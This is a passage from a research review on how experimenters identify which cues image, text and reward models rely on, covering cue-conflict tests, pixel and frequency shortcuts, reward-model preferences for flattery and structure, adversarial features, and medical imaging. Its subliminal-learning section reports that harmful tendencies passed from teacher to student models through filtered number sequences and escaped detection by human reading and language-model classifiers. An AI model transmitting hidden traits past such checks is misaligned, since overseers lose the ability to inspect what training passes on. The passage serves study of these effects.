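Many of the images are hard to recognise, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. Networks restricted to the test's categories named the shape in 20% of images and the texture in 30% on average, so about half of their answers matched neither. The usual score also does not show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

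Kim and colleagues made separate images of pure shapes, such as clocks and hourglasses, and pure textures, such as strawberries and brain coral. They scored networks by how high the right label ranked among all the labels. On a scale where 1 means only texture counts and 0.5 means no preference, a standard ResNet-50 scored 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the older images. But they chose the objects and images to make both cues about equally easy to recognise, so a score near 0.5 partly reflects their choices.

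### Removing a cue instead

Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue at a time in 800 ordinary photographs, rather than putting cues in conflict, and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. Shuffling a 6 by 6 grid disrupted local shape, such as that of an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to grey. Twenty people did the same task.

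| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that this may have looked like a preference for texture in the conflict experiment. The disagreement is partly about the definition of texture, since Geirhos and colleagues count many bottles side by side as a texture, although each bottle has a shape.

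The edits also differed in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, a smoothing filter with nearly the same settings removed about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 tiles removed more than four fifths of the shape. A network that depended equally on both would therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffling. Shuffling also creates seams between tiles, and the researchers acknowledge that these may affect the networks separately from the loss of shape.

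Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to compare edits of equal strength. They described every image by a fixed set of measurements that involve no neural network, and calculated how well these separate the categories:

J = (spread between category averages) / (spread within categories)

damage = 1 − J(edited images) / J(original images)

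Jiang and colleagues reduced texture by blurring the pictures, and disrupted shape by stretching and squeezing each picture as if it were printed on rubber, which leaves no seams. When the damage was similar, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from stretching, so they conclude that the networks rely more on texture.

However, the result may have reversed for some reason other than matching the damage. In a preliminary test without matching, the five networks kept on average 68% of their accuracy after blurring and 72% after stretching, so changing the edits was enough to reverse the average. Blurring also affects shape, and it lowered one of the two measures of shape by 43%. Both measures are crude, because moving a picture five pixels to the side lowers them sharply without changing the object's shape.

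The table shows how much the conclusion about ResNet-50 depends on the edit.

| Experiment | Result for a standard ResNet-50 | What it seems to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting shape and texture (Geirhos and colleagues) | Chooses shape in 22% of counted answers | Texture |
| Pure shapes and pure textures (Kim and colleagues) | Texture preference of 0.49 | Both equally |
| Shuffling or smoothing (Burgert and colleagues) | Keeps 28% or 80% of its accuracy | Local shape |
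| Stretching or blurring (Jiang and colleagues) | Keeps 72% or 64% of its accuracy | Texture |

All these experiments are consistent with a network that depends on both shape and texture, but they don't establish which matters more, because "shape" and "texture" each cover many features and every edit affects a different selection of them. There is better evidence that training changes what a network depends on, because differences appear when researchers apply the same edit to different networks. Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on other kinds of images. Those trained on satellite and aerial images were the most sensitive to losing texture, and those trained on medical images depended more on colour.

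### A twentieth of the pixels

An experimenter can also edit an image pixel by pixel, without naming any feature. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) did this in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, using CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. They blanked out one pixel at a time, always choosing the one whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its own answer. They stopped when 5% of the pixels were left, or about 51 of the 1,024 in each picture. SIS, the search method mentioned earlier, is based on this procedure.

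| What the viewer sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Network (ResNet-18), whole pictures | 95.2% |
| Same type of network, selected 5% of pixels | 94.8% |
| Same type of network, random 5% of pixels | 10.1% |
| People, selected 5% of pixels | 19.2% |

Only four people took part, but the gap is too large for that to matter. Carter and colleagues found that, on larger photographs from ImageNet, a network called Inception v3 needed on average 9% of the pixels to be at least 90% confident. Many of these pixels lay near the border. In a photograph of a pizza, they were mainly on the plate and the table, and in one of a traffic light, they were in the sky.

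Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, because the network is confident about patterns in which people see nothing. To check that the patterns are real regularities in the data, they trained new networks only on the selected pixels of the CIFAR-10 training pictures. These networks reached about 95% accuracy on test pictures reduced in the same way.

This check is weaker than it looks, because the procedure used a network that had seen the whole picture to select pixels that supported that network's answer. The positions of the remaining pixels can therefore reveal the answer, and a new network could learn to use them without learning anything about the objects. Networks trained and tested on a random 5% of the pixels reached 51%. This is more reliable evidence that a few scattered pixels contain a good deal of information, because random selection can't reveal the answer.

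When the researchers selected pixels with one ResNet-18, another ResNet-18 trained from a different random start classified only 25.8% of the reduced pictures correctly. Carter and colleagues infer that the data contain many different patterns and that each network learns its own. But the search may also have found quirks in how one network responds to nearly blank pictures. Even if 51 pixels are enough for the network to classify a picture when the others are blank, it may still depend on the other 973 when they are visible.

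### Frequency shortcuts

An image can also be divided up without naming its features, because any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns are broad and make up large areas of light and dark, while high-frequency patterns are fine and make up small details. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023), Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues removed one frequency at a time from test images of a given class and recorded how much the network's loss rose. They then took the 5% of frequencies that mattered most for that class, removed all the others from the test images of every class, and ran the network again.

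They call a set of frequencies a shortcut for a class if the network still recognises the class from those frequencies and also tends to mistake other classes for it. The table shows three examples from a ten-class dataset.

| Network and class | Recognised in full images | Recognised from 5% of frequencies | Other images mistaken for this class, from the same 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, zebra | 96% | 80% | 12% |
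| ResNet-18, container ship | 94% | 54% | 19% |
| ResNet-18 trained on repainted images, Siamese cat | 96% | 98% | 55% |

Training on repainted images, which made ResNet-50 prefer shape, weakened the shortcut for zebras but created one for Siamese cats. Wang and colleagues describe the new shortcut as based on shape, so a network that uses shape may still use too little of it.

The method applies the same filter to every test image, so the choice of frequencies can't reveal the answer for a particular image, as the choice of pixels could. Some of these shortcuts also worked for a different kind of network. With the frequencies selected for the ResNet-18 trained on repainted images, a vision transformer recognised 92% of container ships and mistook 25% of the other images for container ships. This suggests that the shortcut comes from the data rather than from one particular network.

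The filtered images still look strange, and a network that must choose one of ten classes may default to one class for such images. Removing frequencies one at a time can also miss pairs in which either frequency is enough for the network to recognise the class. The evidence about zebras is more convincing because it includes an ordinary photograph of a person in zebra-patterned clothes, which the network classified as a zebra with 99.8% confidence. Wang and colleagues also tested networks on pictures of horses, counting "zebra" as correct because the shape is similar. ResNet-18 gave that answer only 3% of the time. This is weaker evidence, since "ox" was another of the ten classes and isn't a bad answer for a horse.

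### Finding and testing cues in text

Text is easier to search than images because a short rule can describe many cues exactly. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe an automatic method for finding such cues and testing whether a classifier uses them. Their main example is a task with two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The classifier must decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The method works as follows:

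1. The language model GPT-4o reads small batches of training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that is true or false for any example, such as "the hypothesis contains *no*, *not* or *never*". From 5,000 examples, it proposed 625 patterns.
2. A second language model checks the code, and GPT-4o repairs faulty rules. After the program discards broken rules and duplicates, 172 remain.
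3. A statistical test keeps rules that are associated with one of the labels, and repeats the test on examples held back for this purpose. The program then ranks the survivors by the strength of the association, how often the rule applies and how often it points to the right label. It keeps the top ten.
4. The program looks at examples where the cue is present but its usual label is wrong. If the classifier gives that label more often than it does when the cue is absent, the cue goes on to the last step.
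5. GPT-4o makes a small edit that removes the cue but keeps the relation between the sentences. The code confirms that the cue is gone, and the second language model judges whether the relation is unchanged. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again.

In the last step, the only one that tests dependence, the program compares the classifier's probability for the associated label before and after the edit. It counts a cue as used if the average fall in probability is statistically significant and greater than three percentage points.

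Ravuru and Srivastava applied this to BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models that they had trained for the task. The edits confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table gives five of the cues. An odds ratio of 3 means that the odds of the label are three times as high when the cue is present.

| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
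| The sentences share more than two words | Implied | 3.49 | Yes | Yes |
| Any negation word in the hypothesis | Contradicted | 2.86 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradicted | 5.39 | Yes | No |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradicted | 3.35 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradicted | 10.01 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

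The word "never" shows why one can't infer a model's behaviour from its training data. It appears in several cues that are associated with contradiction. The cue in the bottom row has the strongest association of all ten, as measured by odds ratio, but the edits did not confirm that either model depends on it.

That doesn't establish that the models ignore this cue. Only 27 examples had usable edits, and the average fall of 7.4 points was nearly as large as the 7.9 points for negation words in general. With so few examples, the test had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size observed in BERT. An edit can also remove this cue by changing "always" in the premise and leaving "never" in the hypothesis. The row above it, which rests on 75 examples, is better evidence. Removing that cue lowered BERT's probability of contradiction by about seven points. RoBERTa had learned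 from the same data, but its probability changed by less than three points, and the confidence interval included zero in all three training runs.

A separate test supports the result about shared words. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT using methods meant to weaken the confirmed cues, then tested it on HANS, a collection of sentence pairs in which shared words are misleading. The best method raised accuracy from about 52% to 65%.

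On two collections of film reviews, the method found cues such as "stupid" and "superb", but the edits confirmed none of the 13 it could test. The average changes were less than one percentage point. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express the opinion that the classifier is supposed to detect. The result shows that the models don't need those particular words, but it doesn't support Ravuru and Srivastava's claim that the models have learned to ignore them. The edits had to preserve the meaning, so GPT-4o could replace "terrible" with another negative word, and a long review usually contains other signs of the writer's opinion.

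The method gave very different results for online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. Both models depended on all ten cues the method found, including mentions of religion, race and sexual orientation. Removing religious words lowered the probability of toxicity that BERT assigned by 43 percentage points. The edits removed several cues together by default, but when Ravuru and Srivastava removed one cue at a time, they confirmed that BERT depended on nine of the ten.

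### What reward models prefer

A reward model is trained on human preferences to score answers, and developers use its scores to train language models. If it gives high scores to answers with an irrelevant feature, the language model will learn to produce that feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested how four reward models and three general language models acting as judges responded to five features: length, structure (such as bulleted lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness.

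The researchers had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one feature. A model asked to add a list may also correct the grammar, which might raise the score. They therefore had it rewrite the new answer again to remove the list, and compared the two rewrites, which should both have the corrected grammar.

The reward models' strongest preference was for structure. They preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of cases and the longer one in 60.1%. Whether this is a fault depends on what people prefer, so Bharadwaj and colleagues asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature. The models disagreed with the majority in about 15% of cases for structure, because people liked structure too, but in more than half for jargon and vagueness.

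The training data may have encouraged these preferences, though only slightly for jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the data used to train the reward models. When only one answer contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time, compared with 65.5% for structure. The researchers then trained reward models further on edited pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was marked as worse. The models' average rate of disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

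These tests covered only the five features on the researchers' list. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose the features instead. They show it two answers that the reward model scored differently and ask it for specific behaviours that might explain the difference. A rewriting step then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A proposal passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score. They use the results to train the language model to make better proposals.

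Before this training, about a quarter to two fifths of the proposals passed both tests, depending on the models involved. A quarter would pass if edits moved the score up or down at random. Training raised the best figure to 48%, so more than half of even the best explainer's proposals still failed. Plausible explanations of a score are easy to produce, and the edits are needed to identify which to discard. He and colleagues also mention another method from 2026, in which language models propose and test possible biases in repeated rounds.

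Ravuru and Srivastava applied the first steps of their method to RewardBench2, a collection of human preferences for testing reward models. In the part about safety, the strongest cue was an apologetic refusal, with an odds ratio of 161. They did not run any reward model on edited answers, so this result shows which cues are informative in the data but not whether a reward model uses them. Other researchers look for a reward model's preferences for such cues in its activations, but testing it on edited answers requires only its scores.

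### Side effects of an edit

Automatic checks reduce the side effects of editing but don't eliminate them. A person reviewed 50 of the edited sentence pairs that UNMASK had accepted and judged that five no longer had quite the same relation, for example because "never" had become "rarely". Even a classifier with no shortcut should become less confident of a contradiction after such a change. If the probability it gave to a contradiction fell from 100% to zero in a tenth of the pairs, the average would fall by ten percentage points, more than several of the effects that counted as evidence of a shortcut. The real error is probably much smaller, because the five changes were slight. The same edits had little effect on RoBERTa for three of the cues that BERT uses, so bad edits are unlikely to explain BERT's results for those cues.

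Comparing models on the same edits helps guard against side effects that change the right answer, since these should affect every good model. The comparison helps less when the edits make the inputs unnatural, because one network may be more sensitive than another to seams or blank pixels. Researchers who edit medical scans face the same problem, since removing a mark can leave a patch that no real scan contains.

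### Cues that nobody proposes

An edit can only test a feature that a person or a program has proposed. Language models can easily propose hundreds of features, but each method limits which ones they can propose. UNMASK requires a rule that a computer can check, which excludes most patterns of topic and style. RewardExplainer allows any behaviour that can be described in words, but the language model must first detect it in the two answers.

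Searching through pixels or frequencies requires no such description, but people still have to interpret the result. They could guess that the model depended on stripes to recognize zebras. They could not identify the object in most of the pictures that Carter and colleagues reduced to 51 pixels.

A search for superficial cues that finds none is also hard to interpret. In the part of RewardBench2 about following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate cues passed the statistical test. Ravuru and Srivastava note that they can't tell whether the answers contain no superficial cues or only cues that their rules can't express.

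## Models trained on data in which people see no relevant signal

Planted cues and most edits require somebody to describe a feature first. Researchers can avoid this by training a model on data that look useless or wrong to people. If the model then does better than chance on new examples, it must have learned an informative feature from the data that people missed, even if nobody can say what the feature is. A different model, trained on ordinary data with more obvious features to learn, may not depend on that feature.

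### Photographs with wrong labels

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a model gives a wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many adversarial examples work by changing features that help to classify photographs but that people can't see. Many researchers had regarded such examples as flaws in the networks.

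For a task with two classes, let y be 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and let f(x) be the value of some feature, scaled so that its average is 0. The feature is useful if

average of y·f(x) > 0

It is also robust if the average stays above 0 after the most damaging small change to each picture:

average of the lowest y·f(x + δ) > 0

Here δ can be any change within a limit that the experimenters set. A feature is non-robust if the first average is positive and the second is negative. Imagine that every dog picture contains a faint checkerboard pattern of strength 1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, and every cat picture contains the reverse pattern, of strength −1. The first average is then 1. If δ can change each pixel by up to 3 levels, it can turn the 1 in a dog picture into −2, so the second average is −2. People would not see the pattern or the change, and the dog's muzzle would keep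 its shape.

Real non-robust features are harder to describe than a checkerboard, so Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which only such features could teach a network the right answers:

1. They trained a standard network on CIFAR-10, the collection of tiny pictures in ten classes.
2. They took a training picture, for example of a bird, and chose a target class, such as "cat".
3. They altered the pixels slightly until the network answered "cat".
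4. They saved the picture with the label "cat". To a person it was still a bird, with the wrong label.
5. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with the right labels.

In one version they chose the target class at random for each picture. In another they followed a fixed rule, labelling every bird "cat", for example. They repeated the experiment with larger photographs from part of ImageNet.

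| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, right labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, labels wrong by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The bottom row is the most surprising because the visible features in those training pictures are misleading. A network that had learned to associate beaks and wings with the label "cat" would call ordinary birds cats, and would get almost every test picture wrong. The new network must have learned some other feature of the altered pictures that also occurs in ordinary pictures of cats.

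The first network was trained in the ordinary way, and the alterations changed its answers, so it depends on the altered features. The second network's accuracy shows that at least some of these features are informative. Together, the two results support the conclusion that ordinary networks depend on informative features that people don't see as relevant, which the second result alone would not support.

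### Objections and later findings

A slight alteration might strengthen robust features a little, and the new network might learn from those. Goh (2019) tested this in *Robust Feature Leakage* by training a simple classifier that could use only ten robust features. After training on the set with random labels, it reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, so robust features explain at least part of the 63.3% accuracy. After training on the set with the fixed rule, it reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. The 43.7% accuracy is therefore better evidence that the new network learned from non-robust features.

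Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single network. He searched for alterations that fooled one network but not ten others that differed only in their random starting parameters. These alterations fooled a freshly trained network 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary adversarial alterations. He then trained a network on pictures altered this way, each given a wrong label by a fixed rule. It classified 2.5% of ordinary pictures correctly and gave 75.9% the label the rule would assign, so it had learned only the visible features.

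Nakkiran's result is also a useful control because it shows that fooling one network isn't enough to teach another. In his replication with ordinary alterations, the new network gave the right answer for 23.7% of pictures and the rule's answer for 40.4%. With a different limit on the size of the alterations, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. So when visible and non-robust features conflict, which ones a network relies on more depends on how the experimenters alter the pictures. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

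Nakkiran also considers their definition of a non-robust feature empty, because for every robust feature one can construct a non-robust one that matches it on all the data. The original team acknowledge that the definition needs refinement, but the experiment doesn't depend on it, because the second network would not have learned to classify ordinary pictures from a feature constructed this way.

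A network can learn from wrong labels even if nobody alters the pictures. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10, kept only the 18,768 training pictures that it misclassified, and used its wrong answers as labels. A new network trained on these pictures and labels reached 49.7% accuracy on ordinary pictures. In another test, Wallace used a network that recognised handwritten digits to label photographs of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing with these labels recognised 91% of handwritten digits.

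Wallace concludes that the labels carry information about the network that produced them. Engstrom and colleagues agree, but say that this information is about features. If the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it may label a horse on grass "frog". The second network then learns to associate green with frogs, which helps it recognise real frogs. Anyone can see a green background, so Wallace's experiment shows that a label can look absurd even when people can see the feature behind it. Evidence for features that people can't see has to come from the altered pictures.

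Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) replicated the main result in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, obtaining 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule. They also estimated how often attacks use features that other networks share. When each pixel could change by at most 1 of 255 levels, about half of the successful attacks had almost no effect on the average output of four other networks that differed only in their random seeds. At 8 levels, 0.1% had so little effect. When images altered to fool only one network were randomly flipped, cropped, rotated or changed in colour, that network returned to the right answer about 86% of the time.

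Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubt that non-robust features are "truly" useful. They made one set of pictures containing mainly non-robust features and another containing mainly robust ones. They trained networks on each set without labels, for example to match two altered versions of the same picture, and measured how well a simple classifier could use what the networks had learned. With the matching method on CIFAR-10, the classifier was 79% as accurate when the network had learned from the robust pictures as when it had learned from ordinary ones, and 43% as accurate when it had learned from the non-robust ones. This is a good reason not to treat non-robust features as general knowledge about the objects, but it doesn't contradict the original finding, which is about networks trained with labels.

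People may also be able to recognise some of these features once they know where to look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features are small parts of visible ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A network could respond strongly to a slight change in such a part while a person still saw the whole animal.

### Knee X-rays and refried beans

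In *Scientific Reports* in November 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling described training networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. The X-rays were real and the labels were true, unlike the deliberately wrong labels in the experiments with altered pictures, but the labels should have had nothing to do with the X-rays. Given one patient who avoided refried beans and one who didn't, the network gave the first a higher score about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For beer, the figure was about 73%.

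A knee X-ray is unlikely to show whether a person likes beans. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, the researchers found that networks predicting diet from these X-rays relied on other variables, such as differences in X-ray equipment and the markers of clinical sites. If patients at one clinic ate refried beans more often than patients at another, for example, the clinic's equipment would help to predict their diet even if eating beans had no effect on their knees. The saliency maps didn't reliably expose the problem, and Fraser (2026), in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, calls them spurious.

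The researchers also found that a network could learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. This shows that the image contains information about the year, but not that the networks that made predictions about beans and beer used it.

Removing the unwanted signals had little effect. ZME Science reports that even after extensive processing to make the images more uniform, networks found patterns that people couldn't see. Hill told Dartmouth Health that when the researchers prevented a network from learning one of these features, it learned another that it had previously ignored.

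The retrained network had a substitute for the blocked feature, but the original network may have depended on that feature entirely. So if designers remove a hospital's marker from their training images and the new model is no less accurate, they can't conclude that the earlier model didn't depend on the marker, or that the new one relies on the bone.

The experiment is even weaker evidence about a classifier trained on the same X-rays to detect arthritis. Arthritis changes the joint, so that classifier would have a medically relevant feature to learn, which the networks for beans and beer presumably lacked. It might also use traces of the clinic's equipment. The experiment does show that better-than-chance prediction is poor evidence that a network has discovered something about the body.

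### Number sequences from a model that favours owls

Developers often train one language model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. This is called distillation. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that a student can acquire a teacher's preferences from outputs that seem unrelated to those preferences.

Researchers told a teacher model to love owls and asked it to write sequences of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384". A filter removed any answer that didn't match a strict format, so the remaining data contained no words about owls. The researchers then trained a student model on the numbers, starting from the same model as the teacher but without the instruction to love owls. They asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press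 release about the version of the study published in *Nature*, reports that with GPT-4.1, students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite.

The same thing happened when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step solutions to math problems. Teachers that tended to give harmful answers also passed on this tendency, even after Cloud and colleagues had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. They tried to find the hidden traits by reading many examples and by asking language models to classify the data, but neither method detected the traits reliably.

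The student usually has to start from the same model as the teacher. Numbers written by a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on GPT-4.1 nano but not students based on Qwen2.5, a model from a different company. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because their developer had trained both from the same earlier version. The numbers seem to contain mostly traces of one particular model, whereas the altered photographs contained features that help any network classify pictures, so networks with other architectures also learned from them.

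### Why a shared start matters

Cloud and colleagues prove that if a teacher and student start with the same parameters, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs are.

A hypothetical model with two parameters, u and v, shows how training on numbers can transmit a preference. When asked for a number, the model outputs u + v. The value of u is also the strength of its preference for owls. The student is trained only to output the same number as the teacher. Because u and v affect that number equally, training changes both by the same amount, so the student's preference for owls changes even though it never sees a question about them.

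| Model | u | v | Number | Liking for owls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher, after learning to like owls | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Student from the shared start, after training | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A different start | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Student from the different start, after training | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

Both students learn to write the teacher's number, but the student that shares the teacher's starting point comes to favor owls, while the other comes to disfavor them.

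The general argument is similar. Let d be the small difference between the teacher's parameters and the student's, and let J be the matrix of rates at which the outputs change with the parameters. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd. With squared-error loss, the student's training step is proportional to JᵀJd. The inner product of this step with d is proportional to |Jd|², which is never negative, so the step can't lead away from the teacher.

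This covers only one small training step and doesn't establish how strong a preference the student will acquire. In practice, students take many steps, and in the main experiments they train only on the numbers the teacher wrote, not on the probabilities it gave to every possible number.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the mechanism in two open models. They found that an instruction such as "You love cats" has roughly the same effect as adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations. Training on the teacher's number sequences gave the student a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its sequences, students trained on those sequences acquired almost no preference. Removing the learned vector from a trained student eliminated over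 half of the effect.

On this account, the vector makes a model favour cats and also changes its choice of numbers in ways specific to that model. A student that learns the vector to imitate the numbers also gets the preference. Another model represents cats differently, so the same numbers don't lead it to the same preference. But a single vector may not explain every case. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a student whose accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after training on unrelated data, while the best steering vector raised it only to 48.8%.

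### How hidden and how reliable the signal is

Some of the signal is in simple number frequencies. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often each number came first in a teacher's sequences, then generated new sequences by drawing every number at random according to those frequencies. The random sequences still transmitted 40% to 92% of the teacher's preference for an animal in small Pythia models, and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. A person could easily have counted the numbers in the Pythia data, but would have had no reason to connect the counts with a favourite animal.

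The order of the numbers seems to matter more in other models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that in the experiments of Cloud and colleagues, shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal, although it doesn't change how often each number occurs.

The teacher and student don't need to share starting parameters either, though the effect is much weaker when they don't. Tang and colleagues counted how often a student's preference rose above that of every comparison student. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, this happened in 97% of runs, with a median rise of 35.3 percentage points in those runs. When the two models differed in both their starting parameters and the order of their training data, it happened in 19% of runs, with a median rise of 0.8 points. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap between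 students trained on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that favoured cats. A Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student named them in only a few percent, but it had never done so before training.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a common way to train a small addition to a model instead of changing all its parameters. In their experiments, the effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained the whole model. But Tang and colleagues observed it after training a whole Pythia model, so it isn't only an artifact of LoRA. If one training method fails to transmit a preference, the data may still contain a signal that another method could pick up.

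The effect also depended on the prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a standard opening instruction that began "You are Qwen". When the test included the same instruction, the student mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers. Without it, the student mentioned them in 12.9%, close to the 8.9% for Qwen without this training.

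Subliminal learning concerns what training data transmit to a model. Finding out which part of a prompt produces a particular answer requires a separate experiment on the trained student. Nief and colleagues applied the student's LoRA adapter only where the word "Qwen" appeared in the prompt, and this restored most of the effect for cats and eagles. They could not have learned from the numbers in the training data that this word mattered.

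Similarly, developers who have trained a model on another model's outputs can't infer from the owl experiment that their model has inherited a preference. They would need to compare it with a model trained on outputs from a teacher without that preference, as Cloud and colleagues did. Even those comparison models named the animal or tree in question 12% of the time.

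## Medical scans: hospital markings, and a signal for race that nobody could name

In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays could partly rely on which hospital had taken the picture. A network trained to identify the hospital from the X-ray was almost always right, and pneumonia was far more common in one hospital's X-rays than in another's, so knowing the hospital helped predict pneumonia. The pneumonia networks often did worse on X-rays from a hospital that had supplied no training data.

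*AI pitfalls and what not to do*, an article about bias in medical AI, describes a similar problem with COVID-19, where models learned to recognize which institution an X-ray came from rather than signs of the disease. In 2021, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee examined such models and found that they performed worse on X-rays from new hospitals. Saliency maps and computer-altered X-rays both indicated that the models used features outside the lungs, including the text markers on the films.

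A text marker on a scan is easy to see once someone points it out, but researchers have had much more trouble identifying the signal that lets a network predict a patient's race.

### Predicting race from an X-ray

Radiologists widely believe that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, tested whether neural networks can. They used patients' self-reported race and defined race as a social, political and legal category rather than a biological one. They trained their networks on three collections of more than 220,000 chest X-rays each, from hospitals in Boston, Stanford and Atlanta.

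The networks distinguished Asian, Black and White patients with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 on new X-rays from the same collection, and 0.91 to 0.98 on X-rays from the other two collections. Guessing would give 0.5. Networks could also distinguish Black from White patients in chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.96) and mammograms (0.81).

Gichoya and colleagues then tried to find out what the networks were using. They first tested whether characteristics that differ between racial groups could predict race without the image.

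| Information used to predict race | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |

None of these predicted race nearly as well as the networks did. The networks also predicted race about equally well in patients of similar body-mass index, in men and women, and in different age groups. Among patients whose X-rays showed no disease, AUROC was still between 0.91 and 0.95.

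When the researchers trained a network on data in which diseases were equally common in each group, AUROC was only 0.75, which fits this picture less well. The article lists this result without discussing it. Signs of disease may matter more than the labels suggest, since a label such as "pneumonia" leaves out most of what an X-ray shows. Or the balanced training set may have been too small.

Bone density was another possible source of the signal, because earlier studies had found that it was higher on average in Black patients. The researchers capped pixel brightness at 60% of the maximum, which removes much of the detail in bone, and trained new networks on the resulting images. AUROC for Black patients was still about 0.95, but the researchers could not check how much information about bone remained.

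### Searching the image itself

The researchers also looked for the signal in particular parts of the image. In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the same study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) divided each X-ray into a grid of nine squares. When they blanked out any one square and retrained the network, it distinguished White patients from the others with an AUROC of 0.90 or 0.91. They then trained networks on one square at a time, enlarged to full size.

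| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Middle row | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom row | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

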